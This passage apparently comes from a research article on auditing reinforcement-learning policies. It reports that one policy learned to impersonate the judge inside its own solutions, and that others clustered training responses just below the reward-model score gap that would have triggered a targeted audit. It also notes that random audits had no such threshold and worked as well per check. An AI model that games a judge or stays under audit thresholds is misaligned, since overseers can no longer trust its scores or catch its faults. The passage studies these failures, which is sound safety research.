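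There are early signs of such behavior. In the debate experiments, the policy trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge in its own solutions. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for subtler evasion in their audit experiments. Their targeted audits checked a response whenever the policy's own reward model scored it far higher than a reward model from the other family did. To see whether policies learned to avoid these checks, they applied a test that economists use to detect taxpayers who report incomes just below a tax threshold. They found a small excess of training responses just below the score gap that would have triggered an audit. Random audits have no such threshold, and they worked as well per check as the targeted ones.
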